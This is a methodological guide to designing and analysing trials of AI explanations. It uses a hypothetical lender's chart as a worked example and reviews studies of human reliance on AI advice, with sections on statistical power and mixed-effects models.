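If the average correlation between questions is 0.10, a test with ten questions has a reliability of 0.53 and one with 20 has a reliability of 0.69. At 0.53, almost half the variation in scores is noise, which makes a real effect of the chart harder to detect. Adding questions improves reliability until participants get tired. Rewriting any question that strong participants miss as often as weak ones also helps, because the question is probably ambiguous or has the wrong answer marked as correct.

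A good comprehension test doesn't always need high reliability. A person may know what a minus sign means but not which facts the model doesn't use, so answers to good questions on these two points may be only weakly correlated. The lender still needs a single measure, such as the total score, as its primary outcome, but it can use the answers to individual questions to decide which parts of the explanation to redraw.

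If people take the test twice, for example with the chart in view and then without it, the lender needs two equivalent forms, which are sets of different but equally hard questions. Warren and colleagues divided 80 cases at random into two sets of 40, each with equal numbers of people over and under the limit. Half the participants in each arm practised on the first set and took the test on the second, and the other half did the reverse. The researchers checked statistically for an effect of the order and found none.

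## Measuring whether the explanation improves decisions

A loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which facts the lender's model used and how they affected her score. If she learns this from the chart, the chart has succeeded, whether or not she complains. Loan officers and doctors need to understand a model mainly so that they can make better decisions with it. For them, a comprehension score is only a proxy for the quality of their decisions, and an explanation could raise the score without improving those decisions.

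The lender can test applicants' decisions too. It could give each participant a refusal, a chart and the true facts about an imaginary applicant. In half the cases, the lender's records would contain a mistake, such as a missed payment that belonged to someone else. A useful chart should lead more participants to contest the refusals based on mistakes, without leading more of them to contest the others.

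### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers use the term "surrogate outcome" for a measure that stands in for the outcome they care about. For example, a drug trial can measure blood pressure after twelve weeks, whereas the strokes that doctors hope to prevent may take years to occur.

A surrogate measure can improve while the outcome it stands for gets worse. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a warning sign of sudden death, but the patients who took the drugs died more often than those who took a placebo.

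An explanation can improve comprehension without improving decisions. A loan officer may understand the model well but be too busy to use what she knows. She may learn only things that don't affect her decisions, or come to trust the model so much that she stops checking it. To justify using comprehension as a surrogate for decision quality, the lender would need to compare several explanations and see whether the ones that raise comprehension most also improve decisions most. Showing that officers with high comprehension scores make good decisions isn't enough, because careful people may be good at both.

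If the lender wants to claim that the chart helps officers do their job, it should make their decisions the primary outcome. The comprehension test can then help explain the result.

### Proxy tasks and actual decisions

Researchers often replace the decision an AI is meant to support with an easier proxy task, such as forward simulation. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested similar explanations with both kinds of task. Online participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. In the proxy task, they predicted whether a simulated AI would classify the fat content as above a certain percentage. In the decision task, they saw the AI's answer and judged the fat content themselves.

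Participants saw two kinds of explanation. One showed four photographs of meals that the AI considered similar, and the other listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

| | Proxy task (183 people) | Decision task (102 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the AI that showed similar meals | 62% | 37% |
| Trust with similar meals, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.44 |
| Trust with ingredients, out of 5 | 3.40 | 3.68 |
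| Correct when the AI erred, with similar meals | 40% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI erred, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

People's preferences reversed between the tasks. The proxy task also did not show the most important difference in performance. People who saw similar meals were much better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers (p = 0.01), although they preferred and trusted the AI that listed ingredients. The two tasks gave the same result for overall accuracy, which did not differ significantly between the two explanations.

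Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the tasks demand different amounts of thought. Predicting an AI's answer from an explanation requires studying the explanation, but people making a decision can skip it and accept the AI's answer. Participants may have found the ingredient lists too much work. This is plausible, but the researchers measured mental effort only in the proxy task.

In the decision task, people were right 46% of the time without AI, 68% with the AI's answer alone and 74% with an explanation as well. The gain from adding the explanation is less certain than its p-value of 0.02 implies, because the analysis treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent. Only 19 of those people had seen the AI's answers without explanations. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments, though, and got the same main results.

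Eleven people also did the decision task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the proxy task. Talking about the explanations may have made them study the explanations more closely, although these participants were mostly graduate students and may have differed from the online workers in other ways. The lender can still use think-aloud sessions to find confusing wording, but the sessions are a poor guide to what officers do when they work quietly. For the same reason, officers should make their decisions before they take the comprehension test, or taking the test will lead them to study the chart.

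### Appropriate reliance

An AI's advice helps most when people follow it if it is right and overrule it if it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Measuring it takes two numbers: how often people agree with right advice, a, and how often they agree with wrong advice, b. If the AI is right on a share q of yes-or-no cases, then:

accuracy = q × a + (1 − q) × (1 − b)

Suppose the lender's chart raises officers' agreement with right advice from 80% to 90%, and their agreement with wrong advice from 60% to 80%. If the model is right on 70% of cases, accuracy without the chart is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 68%. With the chart it is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. The result depends heavily on how often the model is right:

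| | Without the chart | With the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with right advice | 80% | 90% |
| Agreement with wrong advice | 60% | 80% |
| Accuracy if the model is right on 50% of cases | 60% | 55% |
| Accuracy if the model is right on 70% of cases | 68% | 69% |
| Accuracy if the model is right on 90% of cases | 76% | 83% |

The officers behave identically in the last three rows, and only the cases differ. If the lender's model is right on 90% of real applications but only 70% of those in the trial, the lender will wrongly conclude that the chart makes almost no difference. If the lender reuses the cases from its comprehension test, half of which the model gets wrong, it will conclude that the chart does harm. A trial of decisions therefore needs the same mix of cases that officers will meet at work.

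Even with the right mix, accuracy alone doesn't show whether the chart helps officers tell good advice from bad. Without the chart, officers agree with right advice 20 percentage points more often than with wrong advice. With the chart, the gap is only 10 points, so they have become worse at telling the two apart. Their accuracy rises only because they agree more often with a model that is usually right. An officer who agreed every time, without reading anything, would be right on 90% of cases, which is more than any of them achieve.

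Researchers should therefore report both agreement rates. Another lender could then put its own model's accuracy into the formula and estimate the chart's effect there. This estimate assumes that the lender's officers would agree with the model at the same rates, but they may not if they see it make more or fewer mistakes.

Agreement also isn't quite the same as reliance, because an officer may agree with advice that matches what she already thought. The lender can ask officers for a decision before and after the advice and count how many decisions change. But asking first may alter behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people performed best when they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing the AI's.

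### Too few errors, or none

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues had 35 neurosurgeons, most of them still in training, decide whether the tumour in each of 25 brain scans was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade. They chose the scans to match the AI's normal performance, and it was right on 22 of them. The surgeons judged each scan alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a colour map of the regions that had influenced the AI.

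The decision counts that Jin and colleagues report are detailed enough to calculate both agreement rates:

| | Alone | With the AI's answer | With the answer and colour map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was right | 86.0% | 91.3% | 91.9% |
| Agreement with the AI when it was wrong | 43.8% | 52.8% | 51.7% |

The AI's answer improved accuracy (p = 0.002), but the colour map made no significant further difference (p = 0.35). After seeing the AI's answer, surgeons changed 44 decisions, always to agree with it, and 36 of those changes were correct. After seeing the map, they changed 13 decisions, nine of them correctly. Surgeons were more likely to want the map when they had disagreed with the AI. Two-thirds of the surgeons wanted it for fewer than 30% of the scans.

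Every surgeon saw the map last, so this was not a randomised trial of the map. By then they had already answered twice and may have been reluctant to change their minds again. The matched cases also included only three scans on which the AI was wrong, and a different three might have given a very different rate of agreement with wrong advice.

The lender could include more of its model's mistakes and weight the results to match real use, as in its comprehension test. Testing officers on 40 applications, 12 of which the model gets wrong, would give a much more precise estimate of how often they agree with wrong advice. But officers have to see the model's answers in this test, and those who notice the extra mistakes may trust the model less.

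Leaving out wrong advice altogether is worse, because the study then cannot show whether explanations lead people to follow bad advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) describes a pilot that used only correct advice, as did the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues. The strep-throat researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair people's performance.

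### Whether a bad explanation works as a warning

Designers hope that an explanation will reveal when an AI is relying on the wrong thing. If a heat map shows that an AI guessed someone's age from the wallpaper behind her, people should trust its guess less. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), Chu, Roy and Andreas tested this with a randomised trial in which 1,058 online workers guessed people's ages from photographs. Every arm with AI used the same model's guesses, so the researchers could vary the quality of the explanation without changing the quality of the advice.

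| Arm | Average error in years |
|---|---|
| No AI | 10.0 |
| The model's guess alone | 8.4 |
| Guess with a heat map from the same model | 8.0 |
| Guess with a heat map from a model that relied partly on the background | 8.5 |
| Guess with a random heat map that avoided the face | 8.7 |

The model's guess improved people's accuracy, but none of the maps significantly changed accuracy or trust, which Chu and colleagues measured by how close people's guesses were to the model's. People rated how easy to understand and reasonable the explanations were, giving the genuine maps 5.37 out of 7 and the random ones 4.71. Some noticed that a map highlighted the wall but followed the model's guess anyway because the age looked about right.

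The trial had enough participants to detect a difference of about a year, so it could have missed a smaller benefit from the genuine maps. But calling the AI "Pat" and giving it a picture led to the same average error of 8.0 years, so any such benefit might not have come from what the maps showed.

Most people treat guessing ages as a game, and professionals might be more alert. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to see AI predictions with or without image-based explanations. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused a patient's breathing to fail. A standard model made the predictions for three patients, and a systematically biased model made them for three others.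 Without AI, clinicians were 73.0% accurate.

| Change from accuracy without AI | Predictions alone | Predictions with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The explanations recovered an estimated 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy clinicians lost when using the biased model (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). Jabbour and colleagues conclude that explanations did not mitigate the harm, which is slightly too strong because the interval includes a recovery of more than half the loss. But even a recovery of 7.2 points would leave clinicians well below their accuracy without AI.

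According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations showed the biased model relying on irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians presumably knew that bone density doesn't reveal pneumonia, but their expertise wasn't enough to make the explanations work as a warning. They may not have known how to read the explanations, or may not have looked at them closely.

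Engineers face a related decision when they choose between two models. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, gave a version of this task to 796 online workers. Participants compared feature-importance charts from two models of Airbnb prices and picked the one they thought would be more accurate in New York. The more accurate model there had been trained on New York listings, and the other on Los Angeles listings.

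People chose correctly 61.6% of the time with SHAP charts and 54.8% with a placebic explanation made of random importance scores. When the models used extra features that were often empty, the figures were 69.5% with SHAP, 60.2% with the random charts and 46.7% with the weights of a simple regression model. Random charts should have given 50%, but Dinu and colleagues suspect that people picked the model with the lower error on the example shown, which was the right choice in six of the ten examples. Without the placebic arm, the effect of that shortcut would have been attributed to SHAP.

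### Written rationales and heat maps

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared explanation formats in a preregistered study of 85 doctors and medical students who were trained to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each judged 80 X-rays with advice from an AI that was right on 70% of them. They saw 20 with the advice alone, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a short written rationale and 20 with both. To limit carry-over between conditions, the researchers told participants that each one used a different AI.

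Participants liked the written rationales best. They thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with rationales, although the two were equally accurate.

Over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four conditions. But when the AI was wrong, people with rationales were 6.2 points less accurate than people with heat maps, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. People with rationales also agreed with the AI more often overall, 67.3% of the time against an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. The worked example has the same pattern, so the rationales would probably have looked better if the AI had been right more often.

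Three radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained. An explanation can be largely correct even when the advice is wrong. For example, it might accurately describe a shadow on the lung that the AI has mistaken for pneumonia. On cases like this, people shown rationales agreed with the AI 10.1 points more often than people shown no explanation, because the true statements made the wrong conclusion more convincing.

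Explanations helped more when their quality matched that of the advice, with good explanations accompanying right advice and poor ones accompanying wrong advice. On those X-rays, people who saw both a rationale and a heat map were 7.1 points more accurate than people who saw only a rationale. Designers may be able to use this finding by trying to build AI systems whose explanations look weak when their answers are wrong. But this isn't a reason for hospitals to show both formats, because the combination had no significant advantage across all cases, and only someone who already knows the diagnosis can pick out the matched ones.

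### Studies in which explanations helped

The evidence so far is mostly discouraging. In the trial of sepsis prescriptions by Nagendran and colleagues, an explanation also added nothing to the AI's advice. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a more positive result. Eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases without AI, then with an AI's recommended dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. Doctors had helped refine the explanations until they fitted medical knowledge.

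| | No AI | AI's dose | AI's dose and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from specialists' dose, in units | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |
| Confidence, out of 10 | 7.18 | 7.79 | 8.49 |

The doses with explanations were significantly more accurate than those without AI, but not significantly more accurate than those with the AI's dose alone. The study is therefore better evidence for the whole system than for the explanation. Every clinician also went through the conditions in the same order, at least a week apart, with the same cases each time, so practice could account for some of the gain. The study had only eight clinicians, so it may have missed a benefit from the explanation. Dose accuracy is another surrogate outcome, since a dose close to the specialists' choice should control a patient's blood sugar but might not.

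Two larger studies found a benefit over the AI's output alone. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* (2024), radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy patients, was 83.8% with explanations and 79.1% without (p = 0.010). Both groups detected 90.4% of the disease, so the explanations must have reduced false alarms, raising the share of healthy patients correctly cleared from about 68% to 77%. This result matters more to a hospital trying to avoid unnecessary follow-up scans than to one worried about missed tumours.

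In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy of 79.9% with AI alone and 82.7% with explanations (p = 0.013).

Explanations can also help lay participants. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) randomly assigned 4,302 online workers to no AI, an AI's prediction, or a prediction with an explanation. The workers sorted written radiology reports into normal and abnormal, and explanations improved their performance. Lay readers could check the explanation against the report, which is much harder with an X-ray.

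### Explanations written by language models

Chatbots usually give reasons for their answers without being asked. These reasons are arguments for the answer and may not reflect how the model arrived at it. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of such reasons in a preregistered experiment with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight difficult factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, with help from an imaginary chatbot called Theta.

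Theta was right on half the questions. It gave an explanation, links to sources, both or neither, and each person saw all eight combinations once. The researchers had prepared the responses in 2024 with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity. The table shows how often people agreed with Theta, with the accuracy that the formula gives for two different mixes of cases:

| Theta's response | Agreement when right | Agreement when wrong | Accuracy if right on 50% | Accuracy if right on 90% |
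|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% | 74.2% |

Explanations made people agree more with the chatbot, Theta, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones, even though people clicked on a source only about a quarter of the time. Sources alone look best if the chatbot is right half the time, but explanations do better once it is right on more than about 75% of questions. A developer could therefore choose the wrong design if the chatbot makes more errors in the test than it would in real use.

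People agreed more with wrong answers than with right ones because Kim and colleagues chose questions that most pilot participants had got wrong. Agreement rates might be quite different for easier questions, or for a chatbot that people knew to be accurate.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One said that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at 213 million and the continent's at 430 million. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers didn't assign the contradictions at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways. If the contradictions did reduce reliance, newer models that contradict themselves less could be harder to catch when they are wrong.

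A trial that compares styles of explanation needs an arm that receives the model's ordinary response. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 101 physicians to no AI, a language model's standard output, a list of possible diagnoses, or step-by-step reasoning. With 23 to 30 physicians in each arm, the trial could reliably detect only fairly large differences.

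### Combining results from different trials

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. In several of them, explanations based on similar examples or named concepts were associated with both better decisions and better opinions of the AI. Heat maps and other displays of feature importance more often improved clinicians' opinions, but their effect on decisions was less clear. These findings fit the trials by Chu et al., Jabbour et al. and Jin et al., and the advantage of showing similar meals in the experiment by Buçinca et al.

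The reviewers call the evidence "methodologically fragile" and rate any study with fewer than ten clinicians as having a high risk of bias. The insulin study would get that rating if it had been about medical imaging.

An earlier review shows why trust is a poor outcome to combine across studies. Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, found ten studies of whether explanations changed clinicians' trust. Five reported an increase, three found no significant effect, and two found that the effect depended on the explanation. In one of those last two, on chemotherapy prescriptions, explanations made clinicians readier to accept an AI's recommendations but did not help them identify the wrong ones, so the added trust was not an improvement.

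A meta-analysis goes further than these reviews by combining the numerical results of several trials into one estimate. For explanations, a single estimate of the change in accuracy could be misleading. In the worked example, the same chart raises accuracy by seven points when the model is right on 90% of cases and lowers it by five when the model is right on 50%. Averaging two such trials would hide this difference. It would be more informative to pool the rates of agreement with right advice and with wrong advice separately. A meta-analysis also needs to separate comparisons with no AI from comparisons with the AI's output alone.

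### Harms

Trials of explanations should record harms as well as benefits, as drug trials do. One possible harm is misplaced confidence. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, explanations raised people's confidence in their final answers from 4.92 to 5.47 out of 7. They also cut the share of people who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65.3% to 27.6%, which made people who had been misled less likely to find out. In the insulin study, adding an explanation to the AI's dose raised confidence by 0.7 points out of 10 but did not significantly improve accuracy.

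Explanations also take time. In the study by Kayser and colleagues, people spent 36.0 seconds on an X-ray with the AI's advice alone and 43.1 seconds when they also had a rationale and a heat map. For a doctor who reads 200 X-rays a day, the difference would add up to about 24 minutes. The time might be well spent if it prevented mistakes, but overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

Explanations can improve decisions on average while making some people's decisions worse. In the melanoma study, 34 dermatologists improved with explanations, 22 stayed the same and 20 did worse. This doesn't prove that explanations harmed those 20, because scores vary between tests and some would have fallen by chance. A decline is more convincing evidence of harm when it occurs in a group that researchers identified in advance. He and colleagues gave clinicians deliberately faulty explanations for ten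 cases and found that the benefit shrank or reversed, particularly for junior clinicians. However, their measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, and only four of the clinicians were junior.

The people affected by the decisions also form subgroups, and an explanation can raise overall accuracy while making decisions about one subgroup worse. Suppose 90% of the lender's applicants are employees and 10% are self-employed. If the chart raises officers' accuracy from 75% to 78% for employees but lowers it from 70% to 60% for the self-employed, overall accuracy still rises from 74.5% to 76.2%.

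The lender should decide which harms to measure before the trial starts. It could record how often officers are highly confident in a wrong decision and how many minutes they spend on each file. It could also report the two agreement rates separately for employees and the self-employed, and for new and experienced officers. The trial may be too small to rule out harm in every group, so a result that isn't statistically significant should not count as proof that a group is safe.

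## Sample size and statistical analysis

The lender has chosen its audiences, comparator and test, but not how many people to recruit. If it recruits too few, the study can fail to detect the benefit of a useful chart or, by chance, show a large benefit from a useless one.

Researchers use a power calculation to choose the sample size. Power is the probability that a trial will find a statistically significant effect if the explanation really has an effect of a certain size. By convention, researchers aim for 80% power and call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

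### People per arm

Suppose the lender scores its ten-question comprehension test from 0 to 100, with each question worth 10 points. Scores within each arm have a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of 15 points. The lender decides the chart is worth sending if it raises the average score by 5 points, or half a question.

With n people in each arm, the standard error of the difference between the arms is:

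standard error = 15 × √(2/n)

An estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all trials would still fall short by chance. For 80% of trials to succeed, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, which makes 2.8 in total. Setting the effect equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for n gives:

n per arm = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

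Here d is the effect divided by the standard deviation, or 5/15 = 0.33. The lender needs 142 people per arm, 284 in total. Because the formula squares d, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. A 2.5-point effect would take about 565 people per arm, and a 10-point effect would take 36.

If a pretest correlates 0.6 with the final score, adjusting for it leaves 64% of the score's variance (1 − 0.6²), so 91 people per arm are enough.

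The lender can find only 80 loan officers. With 40 in each arm, the smallest effect the trial can detect with 80% power is 2.8 × 15 × √(2/40) = 9.4 points, almost a whole question. A pretest would lower that to 7.5 points. If nobody at the lender believes the chart could help officers that much, the trial will probably be inconclusive, and it is better to know this before taking up the officers' time.

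The formula slightly underestimates the number of people needed when samples are small. It gives 63 people per arm for a d of 0.5 and 20 for a d of 0.89, while *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025) gives more exact figures of 64 and 21.

### Choosing the effect to plan for

Many researchers plan for a "medium" effect instead of deciding what size of effect would be worth detecting. Xuan and colleagues assumed a medium effect and calculated that they needed 53 people in each of six conditions, 318 in all. This was enough because their chatbots had large effects.

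The label "medium" can be confusing because Cau and Spano use it for both a d of 0.25 and an f of 0.25, which are different measures. With two equal arms, an f of 0.25 corresponds to a d of 0.5, or 7.5 points in the loan trial. A lender that planned for that effect would recruit 63 people per arm and have only a 46% chance of detecting the 5 points it cares about. More usefully, Cau and Spano calculated the required sample size separately for each hypothesis. The results ranged from 187 to 286 people, and they analysed data from 288, enough for all of them.

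A pilot study gives a poor estimate of the expected effect. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) based its plan on a pilot with 57 people. It fitted a model to the pilot data, simulated studies of different sizes from that model, and found that 300 participants would give over 80% power for the main effects and interactions. Simulation works well for complicated designs, but errors in the pilot's estimates carry over into the results. In the loan trial, a pilot of 57 would estimate the standard deviation to within about 3 points, which is tolerable, but it would estimate the chart's effect only to within about 8 points.

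A d borrowed from an earlier study can also be misleading, because d depends on the length of the test. In *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models*, Brysbaert and Stevens (2018) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,020 people had to recognise 420 words and were about 16 milliseconds faster in one condition than in the other. d was 0.87 when they averaged each person's times over all 420 words, but only 0.19 when they used 20 words, although the underlying effect was the same. Longer tests average out more noise, so a d from a test with 36 questions is too large for one with ten.

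Some researchers calculate power after the trial, using the effect they observed. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) explains that this "observed power" adds no information because it follows from the p-value. When p = 0.05, for example, observed power is always about 50%. A confidence interval is more useful because it shows which effects are compatible with the data.

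### How often researchers justify their numbers

Peters and Carman reviewed 220 papers published up to July 2022 and found that 194 (88.2%) did not justify their sample size. They would have accepted a limited budget or the practice of similar studies as a justification. Of the 126 papers that used only quantitative methods, 111 reported no power analysis.

They also found that 150 papers (68.2%) drew unrestricted conclusions, meaning conclusions about users or people in general. Of these, 127 had not justified their sample size. A single sentence saying "users prefer" rather than "participants preferred" was enough to put a paper in this group, so the 68.2% partly reflects how researchers word their findings.

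They also found that 84 of the 107 papers that had apparently not checked lay users' technical background drew unrestricted conclusions, which is harder to explain away. Larger samples would not have solved this problem, because if most of a panel can program, recruiting a thousand of its members only gives a precise answer about the wrong audience.

A newer review, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), still found that many user studies lacked methodological rigour, and called for standard reporting guidelines. Some studies, such as those by Xuan and colleagues and by Cau and Spano, now explain their sample sizes, but these few examples don't show how common the practice has become.

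### Comparing the effect on two audiences

To find out whether the chart helps officers more than applicants, the lender has to estimate an interaction:

difference in effect = (officers with chart − officers without) − (applicants with chart − applicants without)

Estimating an interaction in a two-by-two study involves four averages, each with its own error. If scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and each cell has n people, the standard error of the interaction is 15 × √(4/n). For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the interaction must be 2.8 times its standard error. Detecting a 5-point interaction therefore requires 283 people per cell, or 1,132 in total, about four times the 284 needed to detect an average effect of the same size.

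Differences between audiences are often smaller than the average effect. The statistician Andrew Gelman explains the consequences in a blog post, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). The factor of 16 assumes that the interaction is half as large as the average effect, and it changes with that assumption. In each row below, the chart's average effect is 5 points:

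| Effect on officers and applicants | Difference | People needed for 80% power | Power with 284 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 points | 2.5 points | About 4,520 | 10% |
| 7.5 and 2.5 points | 5 points | 1,132 | 29% |
| 10 and 0 points | 10 points | 284 | 80% |

A trial of ordinary size is enough for a lender that expects the chart to help one audience and not the other. If the lender expects the chart to help both, but one somewhat more, it probably can't afford a trial large enough to give a conclusive answer.

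Running the small trial anyway could mislead the lender, because any significant interaction it found would probably be an overestimate. Gelman shows that with 10% power, the estimates that reach significance are on average over three times too large. In the first row, the true difference is 2.5 points, but a trial of 284 people that found a significant difference would typically report more than eight. The lender might then pay for a separate chart for applicants to address a very small gap.

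Recruiting more applicants can't make up for a shortage of officers. With 40 officers and 283 applicants in each arm, the smallest detectable difference in effect is 10 points. With an unlimited number of applicants, it would still be 9.4 points, because the uncertainty from having only 40 officers remains.

Abarca and colleagues had five novices and five experts in each of two arms. One arm received the explanations one after another, and the other received the same explanations together. If scores varied as much as in the loan trial, a study of that size could reliably detect only differences in effect of about 38 points or more. They also split people's average ratings at the median into "high" and "low" before comparing novices with experts, which discards information that a study of 20 people needs.

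### "Significant for experts, not for lay people"

In the X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues, only one group of physicians gained significantly, but the two groups' gains did not clearly differ. Researchers often miss this because they test each audience separately and compare only whether each result is significant. Suppose the lender has 80 people from each audience in each arm, and the chart raises officers' scores by 6 points (p = 0.01) and applicants' by 4 (p = 0.09). The difference between the effects is only 2 points, with a standard error of 3.4 (p = 0.55), so these results don't show that the chart works for officers but not for applicants.

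Vanhove (2014), in *Assessing differences of significance*, describes this mistake in the same layout, with two groups and two conditions. Gelman and Hal Stern had made the same point in *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant* (2006). Even p-values that look far apart can come from similar results. In *It’s not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), Gelman compares p = 0.005, which most researchers consider strong evidence, with p = 0.2, which most would ignore. If they come from two identical experiments, the results differ by only about 1.1 standard errors.

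Unequal group sizes make the mistake more likely. Suppose the chart raises both audiences' scores by 5 points, and the lender tests 142 applicants and 40 officers per arm. The lender has an 80% chance of a significant result for applicants but only a 32% chance for officers. In 54% of such trials, the result will be significant for applicants and not for officers. Since experts are nearly always the smaller group, this bias affects the literature on audiences generally.

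Peters and Carman's own results show that a finding can become statistically significant even when the correlation hardly changes. Papers with broader conclusions did not have significantly larger samples (correlation 0.17, p = 0.061). When Peters and Carman left out papers that had not been peer reviewed, the correlation was 0.21 and the result became significant (p = 0.027).

The same caution applies to comparisons between explanations. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* reports that counterfactuals giving a range of values significantly improved understanding over no explanation, and that those giving a single value did not. These two results alone don't show that ranges work better than single values, because that requires a direct comparison of the two arms.

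*Can AI Help Explain AI?* tested its interactions formally. Text from a language model raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.19 to 0.53 points, depending on which of seven charts it accompanied. The interaction between text and chart was not significant (p = 0.43), so the ranking of the charts could easily be due to chance. Frequent AI users gained more trust from the text than others did (p = 0.002), while the equivalent result for understanding narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.054). These two results do not show that experience with AI matters for trust but not for understanding.

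### People and cases as random effects

So far the calculations have treated the ten applications in the test as the only ones that matter. The lender wants to know about applications in general, and the chart may help with some more than with others. A mixed-effects model allows for this. For one person's answer about one application, it can be written:

Y = b0 + b1·T + u + w + v·T + error

As before, T is 1 with the chart and 0 without it, and b1 is the chart's average effect. Of the new terms, u is how much better or worse this person does than average, w is how much easier or harder this application is than average, and v is how much more or less the chart helps with this application than with others. Statisticians call u, w and v random effects because the model treats these people and applications as samples from larger populations. In a crossover, where each person works with and without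 the chart, the model can also estimate how much the chart's effect varies between people.

If both arms judge the same applications, differences in difficulty cancel out, but differences in how much the chart helps do not. Suppose the chart raises scores by 15 points on half of all applications, those where one fact dominates, and lowers them by 5 on the rest. The average effect is 5 points and its standard deviation across applications is 10. With n people per arm and k applications:

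standard error² = 2 × 15²/n + 10²/k

More people reduce only the first term. The table gives the standard error in points, and the lender needs 1.8 or less to detect a 5-point effect with 80% power:

| People per arm | 10 applications | 40 applications | 160 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| 142 | 3.6 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 284 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Unlimited | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

With only ten applications, no number of people is enough. But the lender can avoid giving anyone 160 questions by dividing the applications into sets of ten, as long as both arms cover all the sets. If it knows in advance that the number of dominant facts matters, it can also include equal numbers of both kinds of application, so that the mix isn't left to chance.

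A statistical model that leaves out variation between applications will understate the uncertainty in its estimates. Suppose the chart raises scores by 10 points on half of all applications and lowers them by 10 on the rest, so that its average effect is zero. Analysed this way, a trial with 142 people per arm and ten randomly chosen applications would still find a significant effect about a third of the time, because the ten would often include a few more applications of one kind than the other.

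*Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that researchers who want to generalise to other cases need a random effect for cases. This applies even if they didn't choose their cases strictly at random, as long as they could have used different ones. Bin Rawshan and colleagues included a random effect for participants in their *CoAX* analysis but none for cases. Their p-values therefore give stronger support for conclusions about other people judging the same cases than for conclusions about new cases. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), in which each clinician saw four randomly chosen patient cases, included both random effects in a mixed model for binary outcomes.

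Studies in other fields face the same limit. *Power contours* (2019) notes that in such designs the number of items and the variation between them limit power even with infinitely many participants. In simulations of an online language experiment, *Assessing effect sizes, variability, and power in the on-line study* (2024) found that 20 items and 96 participants gave less than 60% power, while 90 items and 45 participants gave over 80%.

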